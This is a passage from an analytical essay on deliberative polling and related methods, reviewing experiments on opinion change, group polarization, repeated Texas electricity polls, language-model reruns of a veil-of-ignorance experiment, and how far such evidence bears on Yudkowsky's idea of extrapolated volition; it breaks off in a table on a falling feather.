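*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, describes a deliberative poll held around New Haven, Connecticut, in March 2002 that included an experiment on the effects of the sessions themselves. The 132 participants discussed whether to expand passenger flights at the local airport and whether towns should share some of the property tax they collect from new businesses.

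The organizers divided participants into 16 small groups and randomly chose eight of them, with 64 people in total, to discuss the airport on Saturday morning and tax sharing in the afternoon. The other 68 people discussed the topics in the opposite order. Everyone discussed both again on Sunday. Participants answered the same questions by telephone before the event, on paper after the first session, and again at the end.

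By Saturday lunchtime, both halves of the sample had received the same invitation and briefing materials and had spent a morning deliberating. They differed only in the topic they had discussed. If the two halves had changed their opinions on tax sharing by different amounts, the morning session probably caused the difference.

The table shows how much participants preferred voluntary or state-encouraged sharing to full local control. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and a positive number means they preferred sharing.

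| | Before | After first session | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax sharing first | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Airport first | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.23 |

People who had just discussed tax sharing moved 0.31 toward it, while those who had discussed the airport first hardly moved. The airport group then shifted by 0.32 over the rest of the weekend, and the two halves ended with almost the same views on tax sharing.

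Knowledge followed the same pattern. On two factual questions about tax sharing, the average score in the half that discussed it first rose from 24 to 64 percent during the first interval. In the other half it rose from 27 to 34 percent over the same interval, and to 52 percent by the end. Two questions are a crude test, but learning and opinion change matched closely.

The airport results are less clear. The average preference for expanding flights over ending them fell from 0.54 to 0.42 by the halfway point, then barely changed. The fall was 0.17 among people who had discussed the airport by then and 0.09 among those who had not. The data are too imprecise to support Farrar and colleagues' conclusion that most of this change happened before the weekend, while participants were reading the briefing and talking to family and friends. Neither the fall among people who had not discussed the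 airport nor the difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

Farrar and colleagues are more convincing on why opinion about the airport moved less overall. In the previous year the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on airport expansion and mentioned tax sharing only seven times, so most people already had a view on the airport. The researchers point out that such views might be hard to change, either because they are already well informed or because people have become attached to mistaken ones.

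Each session combined small-group discussion with questions to a panel of experts, so the experiment can't show which of the two changed people's minds. Its results are compatible with Goodin and Niemeyer's, since a participant might have listened to the experts, thought quietly and learned little from the group. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* cites one other experiment that tests parts of the method separately, by Sandefur and colleagues (2022).

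Random assignment to small groups lets researchers measure how participants influence one another's opinions. By chance, some groups lean left and others lean right. If group members persuade one another, similar people should leave different groups with different opinions. In *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019) developed a statistical method for measuring persuasion within small groups and applied it to a large randomized experiment. A very large effect would be a problem for deliberative polling, because its estimate of what the public would think should not depend on who sat at which table.

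### The organizers' choices

A slanted briefing is harder to detect than group pressure because every participant receives it. The New Haven experiment provides a little evidence about the effect of briefings. The organizers had sent arguments about tax sharing to the half of participants who discussed the airport first, but by Saturday lunchtime those participants had learned little about tax sharing and their average opinion on it had not moved. The written materials did very little by themselves on that topic, perhaps because many people had barely read them.

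The briefing materials also shape the discussion. Farrar and colleagues explain that moderators try to make sure each group considers all the arguments in the briefing, but they don't do the same for arguments it leaves out. The organizers also choose the experts, and opinion on tax sharing moved only after participants had questioned a panel.

Defenders of the method point to safeguards such as the advisory committee of people with opposing views and the panels of experts who disagree. These protect well against bias toward one side, but less well against an assumption that all the committee's members share or the omission of a proposal that none of them thought worth including.

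The obvious test is to give randomly chosen participants different briefings, which none of these studies did. Farrar and colleagues explain that organizers might be reluctant because participants who get a worse version of the event no longer help to show what a well-informed public would think, and the sample is already small. Organizers could reduce this problem by having two committees each write a briefing they considered balanced. If the two halves of the sample then reached different opinions, the organizers' choices would be part of the reason.

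### Like-minded groups in Colorado

In *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that discussion regularly makes groups more extreme. He gave two main explanations. People in a group that leans one way hear mostly arguments for that side, and they also want the others to think well of them.

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) tested the idea with 63 people in Colorado. Some groups came from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and others from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. The groups discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. Opinions within each group also became more alike, even when people gave them anonymously, so members were not just keeping quiet about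 their disagreements.

Residents of both cities may have been moving toward what they would think with full information, and full information may divide the two cities further. A simpler explanation is that the groups in each city heard only one side of the argument. Either way, a researcher who ran only the Boulder groups and treated their final opinions as considered ones would have reached very different conclusions from one who ran only the Colorado Springs groups.

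Defenders of deliberative polling reply that these were not deliberative polls. The groups had no briefing papers or moderators, and nearly everyone in each group started on the same side.

### What happened in 21 polls

Luskin and colleagues looked for the same problems in real deliberative polls. They examined 2,601 cases from 21 polls, where each case is one small group's opinions on one issue, and put all opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. Homogenization means that the standard deviation of a group's opinions fell. Polarization means that the group's average moved toward the nearer end of the scale. (Fishkin and colleagues measured a different kind of polarization in America in One Room, the gap between Democrats and Republicans.) Domination means that the average moved toward the initial opinion of the group's more advantaged members.

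| Pattern | Share of cases | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarization | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination by men | 46.4% | 0.008 |
| Domination by the better educated | 44.7% | −0.013 |
| Domination by people with higher incomes | 48.5% | 0.000 |

A negative number means that groups became slightly more moderate on average. The average homogenization is also tiny. Only two members of a group of twenty would have to move a tenth of the scale toward the middle to reduce the spread by about that much. The average participant still moved by a fifth of the scale, and the average group by almost a tenth, so fixed opinions don't explain why the patterns failed to appear.

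Luskin and colleagues argue that social pressure should produce all three patterns. If participants weigh the arguments on their merits, each pattern should appear about half the time, depending on how life outside the poll had distorted their opinions. For example, people who get their news from one side may start out too extreme, while people who have never thought about an issue may start too close to the middle. The results are close to half and half, so the researchers conclude that participants mostly weighed the merits.

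The figures are good evidence against these three distortions, but they do not show that participants were weighing the merits. Suppose a biased panel of experts persuaded every group to move to the left. Groups that began on the left would become more extreme and groups that began on the right more moderate, so the average polarization could be close to zero. Forceful speakers could also strongly sway their groups without changing the averages, if they pulled in different directions and were not usually the richer or better-educated members.

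The better educated moved 0.057 toward the less educated on average, while the less educated moved 0.023 toward the better educated. Some of this movement would probably happen without any discussion, because random variation in a small group's first answers can exaggerate the gap between two sets of people, and the gap would then tend to shrink when they answered again. Still, deliberation didn't lead the less educated to defer to the better educated, which critics had feared.

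### Which differences matter

Luskin and colleagues suggest three features of deliberative polls that might explain why other kinds of discussion produce stronger effects:

- Participants do not have to reach a joint decision, so they have less reason to go along with an emerging majority.
- Moderators discourage votes, shows of hands and statements such as "I prefer policy X", so people do not commit themselves in public or find out which side is winning.
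- Organizers draw a random sample and assign people to groups at random, so most groups contain a range of opinions.

Schkade and colleagues put like-minded people together in the Colorado groups, asked them to try to reach a decision, and gave them no balanced materials or experts. Deliberative polls differ in all three ways, so comparing them with Colorado can't show which differences mattered. The mix of people seems the most likely explanation, because Sunstein's account depends on members hearing mostly one side. A briefing and a panel could supply some of the missing arguments, but members would still want to be liked by people who all lean the same way.

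The first feature has some independent support. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups all had to agree on a rule, and they moved toward the option that was already ahead. But the experiments had no comparison groups that only talked.

No single test confirms the whole explanation. Luskin and colleagues say there is little systematic evidence yet on individual design features. The main exception they name is Karpowitz and colleagues' experiment on gender and voting rules. They also cite Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019) in support of the point about mixed groups. They still call for experiments that vary consensus-seeking, random sampling and random assignment, because they cannot say how much each contributes.

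### A shared ordering without agreement

Another way to judge deliberation is by what it does to the pattern of opinion across a whole group. This matters because a majority can have preferences that make no sense when put together. Suppose that three equal groups of voters rank three sources of electricity:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Coal | Gas | Wind |
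| Group 2 | Gas | Wind | Coal |
| Group 3 | Wind | Coal | Gas |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer coal to gas, groups 1 and 2 prefer gas to wind, and groups 2 and 3 prefer wind to coal. Every option therefore loses to another by two to one, so the question of which option the majority wants has no answer. If voters first choose between coal and gas, coal wins and then loses to wind. If they first choose between gas and wind, gas wins and then loses to coal. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore decide the outcome.

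The cycle disappears if everyone ranks the options along a shared line. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) give the example of a line from cheap and dirty to clean and expensive, with coal at one end, gas in the middle and wind at the other. A person's preferences are single-peaked on this line if the person has a favourite and likes the other options less the further those options are from it in either direction. Group 3's preferences aren't single-peaked, because it likes both coal and wind better than gas.

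Suppose the members of group 3 learn that gas is cleaner than coal and change their ranking to wind, gas, coal. Gas now beats coal and wind by two to one each. The three groups keep their different first choices, but the majority now has a stable preference.

List and colleagues looked for this effect on 13 issues in nine deliberative polls. For each issue, they found the line that fitted the most participants and calculated the share it fitted. They also measured agreement on first choices, in effect by the chance that two randomly chosen participants have the same favourite. The table shows four of the issues. The Texas poll, for Southwestern Electric Power, asked about conservation, new fossil-fuel plants, wind or solar power, and buying electricity from elsewhere.

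| Issue | Fit one line, before → after | Same first choice, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Tax sharing, New Haven | 52% → 80% | 32% → 31% |
| Electricity policy, Texas | 41% → 56% | 52% → 37% |
| Airport, New Haven | 77% → 81% | 55% → 50% |
| Head of state, Australia | 83% → 78% | 39% → 47% |

Across all 13 issues, the share of participants whose rankings fitted one line rose by an average of 10 percentage points. It rose by 14 points on issues that had received little public attention and didn't rise on the three that had received the most. Agreement on first choices increased on only four issues and fell slightly on average.

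Part of this rise may come from people forming a ranking for the first time. In the Texas poll, only 149 of the 232 participants had a single first choice beforehand, compared with 224 afterward. List and colleagues' definition requires a favourite, so people without one presumably counted as not fitting the line. If so, the share who fitted the line among participants with a favourite fell from about 63 to 58 percent. The same calculation cuts the average rise across the 13 issues from 10 points to about 5. On tax sharing in New Haven, though, the share still rises from 57 to 82 percent, so people making up their minds doesn't explain the whole rise there.

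Critics have suggested that participants might copy the rankings of politicians they like, which would also put them on a shared line. List and colleagues reply that the change was larger among people who ended up knowing more. On the ten issues with enough factual questions to check, the share who fitted a shared line rose by 15 points among the better informed and 5 points among the rest. The New Haven experiment also supports their reply. During its first interval, the share rose from 47 to 78 percent among people who discussed tax sharing and from 56 to 63 percent among those who discussed the airport.

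This is a good reply to the charge that participants copied politicians, but they may have learned the shared line from the organizers. The New Haven options ran from full local control through voluntary and state-encouraged sharing to compulsory sharing, so the questionnaire already presented them as steps along a scale. The effect was largest on this issue, and List and colleagues had predicted a larger effect where the options have a natural order. However, it also appeared on most of the less prominent issues without such an obvious order. Even so, a line from cheap to clean energy leaves out jobs and the risk of power cuts, and someone who cares most about those could have good reasons for a ranking that doesn't fit.

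### Do people's preferences fit their reasons?

Niemeyer and Dryzek propose a test that uses people's reasons as well as their preferences. If people have considered an issue properly, those who share values and beliefs about it should prefer similar policies, and those who don't should prefer different ones. They call this inter-subjective rationality. It doesn't require the group to agree, and researchers can measure it without knowing the right answer.

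In *Understanding Deliberative Citizens*, Niemeyer, Ayirtman and Hartz-Karp describe a method in which, before and after the event, participants sort a set of statements about the issue to show their point of view and separately report which policies they prefer. Researchers can then compare how similar each pair of participants is in their reasons and in their preferences. A jury of twelve has 66 such pairs. If the two kinds of similarity match better after the event, preferences have come to fit reasons more closely.

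In the Bloomfield jury, preferences and reasons matched poorly, because people with very different reasons had similar preferences. Niemeyer and Dryzek describe one group that put the local community first and believed the road did no environmental damage, and another that put the environment first and believed it did. People in both groups wanted to upgrade the road, the first because it would help the community and the second because they thought a better road would send less soil into the water.

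In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer and his co-authors present a later version of the measure and use it to assess how well citizens reason together. They argue that people reason poorly alone but not in groups, provided the setting is right. People may think better in private when they expect to explain themselves to others, so a group could improve their reasoning even before anyone speaks. That would make the argument consistent with the finding that the Bloomfield jurors changed their minds mostly before the formal discussion.

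The measure has two weaknesses as a test of good reasoning. Two people can sensibly support the same policy for different reasons, as the jurors who wanted to upgrade the road may have done, but this lowers the score. A group can also score well when its members share a mistake. Two jurors who mistakenly believed the road did no harm and wanted to upgrade it would match as well as two who had the facts right.

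## Do repeated runs and other methods give the same answer?

Repeated deliberative polls usually moved opinion in the same direction but by very different amounts, and on electricity deregulation the direction also varied. Studies of how opinion varies with knowledge confirm some of these shifts and cast doubt on others. Groups of language models tend to choose the same rule behind the veil as human groups did, but their choices vary with the model and the language, and their training data may have included descriptions of the original experiment.

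If a second poll with new participants and new experts produces the same shift in opinion, the first result probably wasn't due to the particular people who took part. But the second poll will also reproduce any bias built into the method. A different method can reveal that bias if it doesn't share it.

### Eight polls on electricity

Texas regulators required electricity companies to consult their customers about how to meet future demand, and eight companies did so with deliberative polls between 1996 and 1998. Luskin, Fishkin and Plane (1999), in *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes*, treat the eight events as a test of whether the method gives repeatable results. Each event had between 170 and 232 participants, who discussed much the same options: building fossil-fuel plants, building renewable ones, reducing demand through efficiency, and buying power from elsewhere. Of the 231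 experts who appeared, 141 took part in only one event and none took part in all eight.

The first three polls took place in the summer of 1996 and used nearly identical questions. Luskin and colleagues combined the answers into indices running from 0 to 1. The table shows how far the average moved on some of these indices.

| | Corpus Christi | Abilene | Shreveport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build fossil-fuel plants | +0.18 | +0.09 | +0.06 |
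| Import power | +0.07 | +0.25 | +0.15 |
| Reduce demand through efficiency | +0.14 | +0.11 | +0.15 |
| Competition between utilities is good | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Use renewable sources | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Keep costs low | +0.01 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

Every change is statistically significant except the first one for keeping costs low. Luskin and colleagues stress that no question showed significant shifts in opposite directions in different cities. This is a real success, but the test is easy to pass, because a large shift in one city and none in the next would count as agreement.

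The sizes of the shifts agree much less well. Only the shift toward efficiency was about the same everywhere. Support for importing power rose more than three times as much in Abilene as in Corpus Christi, and judging by the precision of the Corpus Christi figure, the gap is too large to be chance. Opinion on competition fell four times as far in Shreveport as in Corpus Christi. Customers may have had good reasons to respond differently to the same information, since their companies had different plants and needs. But a company that had run only one of these polls could not have known whether its figure was typical.

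Luskin and colleagues also point out that the share of questions with a significant change in opinion was similar in all eight polls, ranging from 32 to 52 percent. This is much weaker evidence of repeatability, because the shares would be the same even if participants in Dallas had moved in the opposite direction from participants in Amarillo.

### Where the polls disagreed

On deregulation, participants in the first three polls became less favourable to competition between utilities, although the briefing materials and panels hardly mentioned it. By the other five polls, deregulation was a prominent political issue in Texas, and the materials and experts dealt with it directly. Support then rose in some polls and fell in others, and most changes were not significant.

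The early shift against competition seemed reliable after three repetitions, but it did not persist once participants discussed the subject properly. Luskin and colleagues describe it as a side effect of learning about other things. People who had just spent a weekend hearing about reliability and the needs of poor customers may have become wary of competition without ever hearing the case for it. The five later polls also had different customers and questions, so the change in the briefing may not fully explain the different result. Still, the example shows the risk of treating answers as considered opinions when participants have not considered the question.

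Results on renewable energy depend on the question. Lehr, Guild and colleagues (2003), in *Listening to Customers*, report that before the events, renewables were the most popular answer to what the company should pursue first. Afterwards, efficiency gained in all eight polls, and renewables lost ground in many of them, sometimes by a lot. In the first three, efficiency ended up narrowly ahead, according to *Consumer Opinions*. Yet across the eight polls, the share of participants willing to pay something extra for wind or solar power rose from 52 to 84 percent. In UT Austin's *Houston residents show dramatic shift in opinion about future energy sources* (1998), Fishkin announced that strong support for renewables had grown.

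These findings are compatible. Luskin and colleagues think that participants arrived believing renewables could do nearly everything, then learned that renewables were expensive and could not yet meet most of the demand, but that a few dollars a month would pay for a useful amount. Participants could sensibly stop ranking renewables first and still offer to pay more for them. But "deliberation increased support for renewables" and "deliberation reduced support for renewables" are both fair descriptions of the same polls, so a claim that a result has been repeated means little without knowing which question it refers to.

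Lehr and colleagues also noticed that, across the series, participants' choices between energy sources changed more than their answers about what they valued, such as having enough electricity or making sure that everyone's basic needs were met. The main exception was that participants came to see the lowest possible price as less important. This fits the idea that people were learning how to get what they already wanted, as Fred does when he finds out which box has the diamond.

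The eight polls shared some possible sources of bias that repeating them would not reveal. Only about 8 percent of the people the pollsters tried to reach took part. On 6 percent of the policy questions, about what chance would produce, participants differed significantly from people who gave an interview but did not attend. Nobody knows what the majority who never gave an interview thought. Every poll also relied on a committee of interested groups to decide what counted as balanced. Much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the method. Fishkin was director and Luskin research director of a center that received fees from its trademark. *Educated Opinions* (Jones, 1997) shows that two of Lehr's co-authors had worked on the polls. Jones was a communications consultant for the parent company of the first three utilities.

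A more recent repetition also had mixed results. Two proposals from the 2019 America in One Room poll were tested again in Pennsylvania in 2025. Support for protecting people brought to the US illegally as children rose both times. Savings bonds for newborns lost support among Democrats both times, but the second fall was about a sixth as large as the first.

### Do the changes last?

A considered opinion that disappears within weeks may have been a reaction to the event. But people may also have lost a better-informed opinion as they forgot what they had learned, so fading does not prove that the opinion was mistaken. A shift that lasts is harder to attribute to a charismatic speaker or the wish to get along with a small group.

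The Texas evidence on this point comes from a single survey. More than a year after the Corpus Christi poll, the company wanted to charge customers between 25 and 50 cents a month for a new wind farm. It described the project to participants in the poll and asked whether the amount was too much, too little or about right. They found the plan acceptable and thought the company might do even more. Lehr and colleagues conclude that "their opinions had not changed with the intervening time".

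The survey can't support that conclusion, because it did not repeat the original questions. According to Jones, participants in Corpus Christi had said at the event that they would pay an extra $5.56 a month to include renewable plants. Fifty cents is less than a tenth of that. They could have lost most of their enthusiasm and still approved of the wind farm.

The follow-up to America in One Room was much better, because it had a control group. Fishkin and his colleagues surveyed both groups again about a year after the 2019 event. They reported in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024) that participants differed significantly from the control group in both how they intended to vote and how they voted, which they attribute to greater political engagement. The weekend therefore had some lasting effect. However, a vote for a candidate combines views on dozens of issues with a judgment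 of the person, so it doesn't show whether Republicans who became more favorable toward refugees at the Dallas event still felt that way.

Part of a shift can also disappear as soon as people leave the group. In the Lyon experiment on dividing money, support for the equal division grew during the chat, but about half of that gain disappeared when people joined new groups. Deliberative polls collect the final questionnaire at the end of the event, when any loyalty to the group is probably strongest.

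### Estimating informed opinion from a survey

Some political scientists estimate what an informed public would think without gathering anybody in a room. Luskin and colleagues name Larry Bartels (1996) and Scott Althaus (1998) among those who used ordinary surveys for this purpose. The surveys ask people for their opinions, their background and the answers to some factual questions about politics. The researcher then works in three steps:

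1. Fit a statistical model of how opinion depends on background, on knowledge, and on the combination of the two.
2. Give every person in the sample the highest knowledge score, leave everything else about them unchanged, and use the model to predict their opinion.
3. Average the predictions.

In its simplest form, the model is

opinion = *a* + *bX* + *cK* + *dXK*

where *X* is a background characteristic and *K* is knowledge. The last term matters because the same information may push different people in different directions. Learning how a tax works could make people who would pay it more hostile and people who would benefit from it more supportive.

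In an invented example, a city is considering a charge for driving into the centre. Drivers are 60 percent of the population.

| | Share of population | Share who are well informed | Support among the poorly informed | Support among the well informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 60% | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Non-drivers | 40% | 25% | 60% | 70% |

An ordinary poll would find 30 percent support among drivers and 62.5 percent among non-drivers, or 43 percent overall. To estimate informed opinion, the researcher assumes that all drivers would think like well-informed drivers and all non-drivers like well-informed non-drivers:

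0.60 × 40% + 0.40 × 70% = 52%

The charge therefore goes from losing to winning. Looking only at people who are already well informed would not be enough. Their support is 47.5 percent, but three-quarters of them are drivers, so the figure partly reflects who follows the news.

Bartels applied the method to six US presidential elections between 1972 and 1992. He estimated that sitting presidents did about 5 percentage points better, and Democrats almost 2 points better, than they would have done with a fully informed electorate. Individual errors only partly cancelled out.

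The method has an advantage over a deliberative poll because no moderator, briefing or group can influence the result. Its weakness is that it assumes poorly informed drivers would, if they learned more, think like the drivers who are already well informed. The two groups may differ in ways the survey did not measure. Suppose worry about air pollution leads some drivers both to support the charge and to read about it. Informed drivers would then favour the charge more than uninformed ones even if reading changed nobody's mind. Giving the other drivers the same facts would not make them worry as much about pollution, so the estimate of 52 percent would be too high.

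The choice of factual questions also matters. Surveys usually test general political knowledge, such as which party controls the legislature. Martin Gilens showed in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001) that facts about a particular policy affect people's preferences independently of general political knowledge, even among people who know a lot about politics. A model that raises everyone's general knowledge to the maximum would miss those effects. In the example, someone could name every member of the city council and still not know how the charge would affect traffic.

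### Knowledge and change in the same polls

These estimates have quite different errors from a deliberative poll, so agreement between the two would be good evidence for both. The first three Texas polls allow a rough comparison. Luskin and colleagues modelled how far each participant's opinion moved, using their starting opinion and the share of factual questions they got right at the end. One can use these figures to calculate the expected change for someone whose starting opinion was average.

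| | Actual average change | Expected with half the answers right | Expected with all the answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import power | +0.16 | +0.15 | +0.21 |
| Use a mix of sources | +0.15 | +0.12 | +0.20 |
| Competition is good | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Build fossil-fuel plants | +0.11 | +0.12 | +0.04 |
| Reduce demand through efficiency | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.14 |
| Use renewable sources | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.04 |

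On the first three indices, better-informed participants moved further in the same direction as the whole sample, as one would expect if information was driving the change. On fossil-fuel plants, the sample became more favourable, but the people who ended up knowing the most moved the least. This shift recurred in all three cities, so it would have passed a test of repetition, but of all the shifts it looks least like what a well-informed public would think.

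Knowledge made no detectable difference for efficiency and renewables. This counts slightly against Luskin and colleagues' explanation that support for renewables fell because participants became more realistic, since support should then have fallen most among those who learned most. But the knowledge questions covered topics such as which agency regulates electricity prices and which fuel releases the most emissions. None covered the cost of wind or solar power, so participants could have become more realistic about those costs without scoring higher.

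This comparison falls short of Bartels's method because everyone in it had attended a deliberative poll, it used only five to seven factual questions, and its model leaves out people's backgrounds. Leaving out backgrounds probably matters least, because Luskin and colleagues found that age, income, education and similar characteristics explained between 1 and 7 percent of the variation in how people's views changed.

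### Language models behind the veil

Researchers have also started to rerun experiments with AI systems in place of people. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) reran Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with AI agents. Each agent was a language model told to behave like a college student. The agents ranked the four rules, made practice choices and saw what they would have earned under each rule. They then took turns speaking for up to ten rounds and voted by secret ballot. The money was only a number in a bank balance that the program updated. Unlike the students in the original experiment, the agents could not propose their own rules.

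Deck and colleagues compared groups of AI agents with the 34 human groups in the standard version. They used three of Google's Gemini models in the main run, then repeated the experiment with three Chinese models, three other American models, and agents working in English, Mandarin or Spanish.

| | Floor constraint | Maximum floor | Maximum average | Range constraint | No agreement | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
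| Humans | 23 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 34 |
| AI agents, main run | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 33 |
| Chinese models | 15 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 33 |
| Other American models | 21 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 33 |
| English | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 34 |
| Mandarin | 27 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 34 |
| Spanish | 17 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 15 | 34 |

Deck and colleagues conclude that AI groups favour the same rule as human groups but agree on it more often. The first claim holds for the main run, but the second rests on a poor comparison. All seven human groups that failed to agree were in the Warsaw sessions, which had a time limit by mistake, though Deck and colleagues list the human sessions as having unlimited time. Among groups that did agree, 23 of 27 human groups (85 percent) and 29 of 30 AI groups (97 percent) chose a floor constraint, a difference that chance could easily produce. The individual rankings are better evidence of uniformity,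 since they converged on the group's choice more strongly among agents than among students.

The other rows matter more. With the Chinese models, the difference principle won almost as many groups as the floor constraint, although it had won only one of 81 human groups. Someone who had run only that version would have reported strong support for Rawls. The models' nationality may not be the reason, because the three Chinese models also differ from the others in size and training, and the two sets of American models did not match each other either. In the Spanish run, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree, even though the models were the same as in the main run. Deck and colleagues report that the Spanish-speaking agents started with more varied rankings and kept more of that variety throughout, but do not know why.

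Human groups varied much less. Students in Poland and North America chose nearly the same mix of principles, though they differed on how high to set the floor. Translation made more difference to the language models' choices than living in a communist or a capitalist country made to the students', which suggests that the models are not good substitutes for people.

### Memory or reasoning?

Even the close match in the main run is hard to interpret. Frohlich and Oppenheimer published their book in 1992, and other researchers have discussed it ever since, so the text used to train language models very probably includes descriptions of the experiment and its result. An agent that reads about four rules for dividing income and a veil of ignorance may simply reproduce that result. Deck and colleagues did not test whether their models recognized the study.

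Memory of the published finding cannot explain all of their results, since agents that were only repeating it would not have chosen the maximum floor in 14 groups. But the agents may also have drawn on Rawls's own argument for the difference principle, which is far more famous than the experiment.

The same doubt applies to larger comparisons. Deck and colleagues cite a 2025 project by Cui, Li and Zhou, who used language models to rerun 156 published psychology and management experiments. The models reproduced between 73 and 81 percent of the main effects, but only 46 to 63 percent of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. The models may simulate people fairly well in simple cases and less well in complicated ones. They may also have memorized the studies' headline results better than the details.

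One way to tell whether a language model is remembering or reasoning is to change an experiment so that the famous answer becomes wrong. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, did this with several economic games, including the ultimatum game. In that game, one player offers to split 100 points and a second player accepts or rejects. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, but people often reject offers below about a third. In the altered version, the second player got 40 points for rejecting, so a player who wanted the most points should reject anything under 40.

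Only one of the 12 models set its limit in the right place. Another, Qwen3-32B, had no clear limit in the normal game. In the altered game it had one at about 30 points, close to the usual human figure, and it accepted offers of 33 and 37 when it could have had 40. This looks very much like memorized human play. All 12 models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and the one that succeeded was the only one trained to reason, so larger reasoning models might well do better.

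Bin Tareaf also found that trivial changes could have large effects. Listing the same two actions in the opposite order cut one model's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points. In a game about a shared fund, eight of 11 models contributed about as much as people do in the first round, but none matched people by the tenth. That is a bad sign for simulated deliberation, where the main interest is in what happens after participants start to influence one another.

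Someone could test the veil experiment in the same way. The payoff tables could make a floor constraint a bad bargain, for example by having it cut the average payoff sharply while barely raising the lowest, or the booklet could offer rules that no published study has tried. If agents still chose a floor whatever it cost, they would probably be reciting published results. If they responded to the costs, and new groups of students given the same tables did the same, the match would be evidence that agents can predict people's choices. Without such a test, the 29 groups add very little to the 23, because they may be the same evidence counted twice.

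## Can these methods test what people would want under idealized conditions?

Deliberative polls and veil experiments can test some assumptions about idealized choice, such as that better-informed people will agree, but they cannot show what people would want under fully ideal conditions. Extrapolating from a weekend of discussion to a fully informed humanity requires assuming that opinion would keep moving as it did over the weekend, and the evidence so far gives little reason to assume that.

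### Yudkowsky's conditions one at a time

Yudkowsky, who wanted a powerful AI to act on humanity's extrapolated volition, warned that calling a procedure an extrapolation of someone's volition does not make it one. Someone could give that name to a process that imagines a person as a potted plant and reads messages in the movement of the leaves. How well a deliberative poll approximates extrapolated volition depends on how closely it meets his conditions.

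Deliberative polling comes closest to meeting the condition that people know more, since participants usually do better on factual questions afterwards. But Yudkowsky had far more learning in mind. In one example, he asks what Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, would want an AI's code to look like. Fred would need years of education and would have to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, while a poll can only pass on what its experts already know.

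Fred may also need to learn about himself. In Yudkowsky's story, Fred's stated reason for wanting to kill Steve hides his hatred, which the AI finds by looking inside his mind. A participant can correct their beliefs about prisons by reading a briefing on crime, but they can't learn from it that their wish for longer sentences comes from an old grudge.

Deliberative polls match the condition of thinking faster much less closely. Extra time can partly make up for a lack of speed, and a weekend gives people more time than they would normally spend on a public issue, though in Manchester each question got only a few minutes. Yudkowsky also counts thinking with more neurons or more computing power, and a poll gives participants neither.

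Nothing in a deliberative poll makes participants more like the people they wish they were. Moderators ask them to listen and be civil, but those requests reflect the organizers' idea of a good citizen, while Yudkowsky's condition depends on each person's own ideals. Researchers can't simply ask people for their ideals and hold them to the answers, because most participants in Andersson and colleagues' experiment dropped a principle once they saw that their choices conflicted with it.

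The last of these conditions is that people had grown up farther together. A poll brings people together for only a few days, with strangers mostly from one country, rather than for years among people who are changing too. Some of the group's influence may also fade after participants leave. Organizers do select among social influences when they train moderators and balance their panels. Yudkowsky similarly thought the extrapolation might leave out some influences, such as the most appealing trash-talk TV show.

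Yudkowsky's other conditions concern how clear and how widely shared the resulting wishes are, and a poll can provide some evidence about both. He used "spread" for unpredictable wishes, as when a person has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. It is a sign of spread if random groups from the same population end up with very different opinions. He used "muddle" for contradictory wishes, as when a person would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not. Support for conflicting proposals among the same people is a sign of muddle.

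Veil-of-ignorance experiments test a different condition, because they take knowledge away. A fully informed person would know their own place in society, so a choice behind the veil is not direct evidence of what that person would want. It could be indirect evidence if people wish they were fairer than they are. In that case, becoming more like the people they wish they were would include judging more impartially. The experiments show how impartiality can change a judgment, as it did when older people considered who should get a ventilator.

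It is also unclear what would count as a better veil. Hiding people's values as well as their incomes would bring an experiment closer to Rawls. But Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher Stephen Darwall's warning that people who are too far removed from everything they care about have "no basis for choice". Hiding the odds would also bring an experiment closer to Rawls, but further from Harsanyi, who assumes equal chances.

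### Motion in a vacuum

The best argument for testing these theories is Frohlich and Oppenheimer's comparison with theories of motion in a vacuum. Physicists test such a theory under imperfect conditions by using further theories about how the imperfections affect the result. If its predictions do not improve as conditions approach the ideal, the theory "becomes uninteresting". Frohlich and Oppenheimer think we should also give less weight to a theory of justice that fails in this way. They also cite Plato, who admitted that his ideal state could not exist and asked only how closely a real one could approach it.

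A falling feather shows why this works in physics. Suppose air resistance keeps the feather from falling faster than 1 metre per second. The table shows how long the feather takes to fall 2 metres in a tube as a pump removes the air, assuming that resistance depends on air density and the square of the feather's speed.

| Air left in the tube | Time to fall 2 metres |
|---|---|
| All of it | 2.07 seconds |
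| One tenth | 0.85 seconds |
| One hundredth | 0.66 seconds |
| None | 0.64 seconds |

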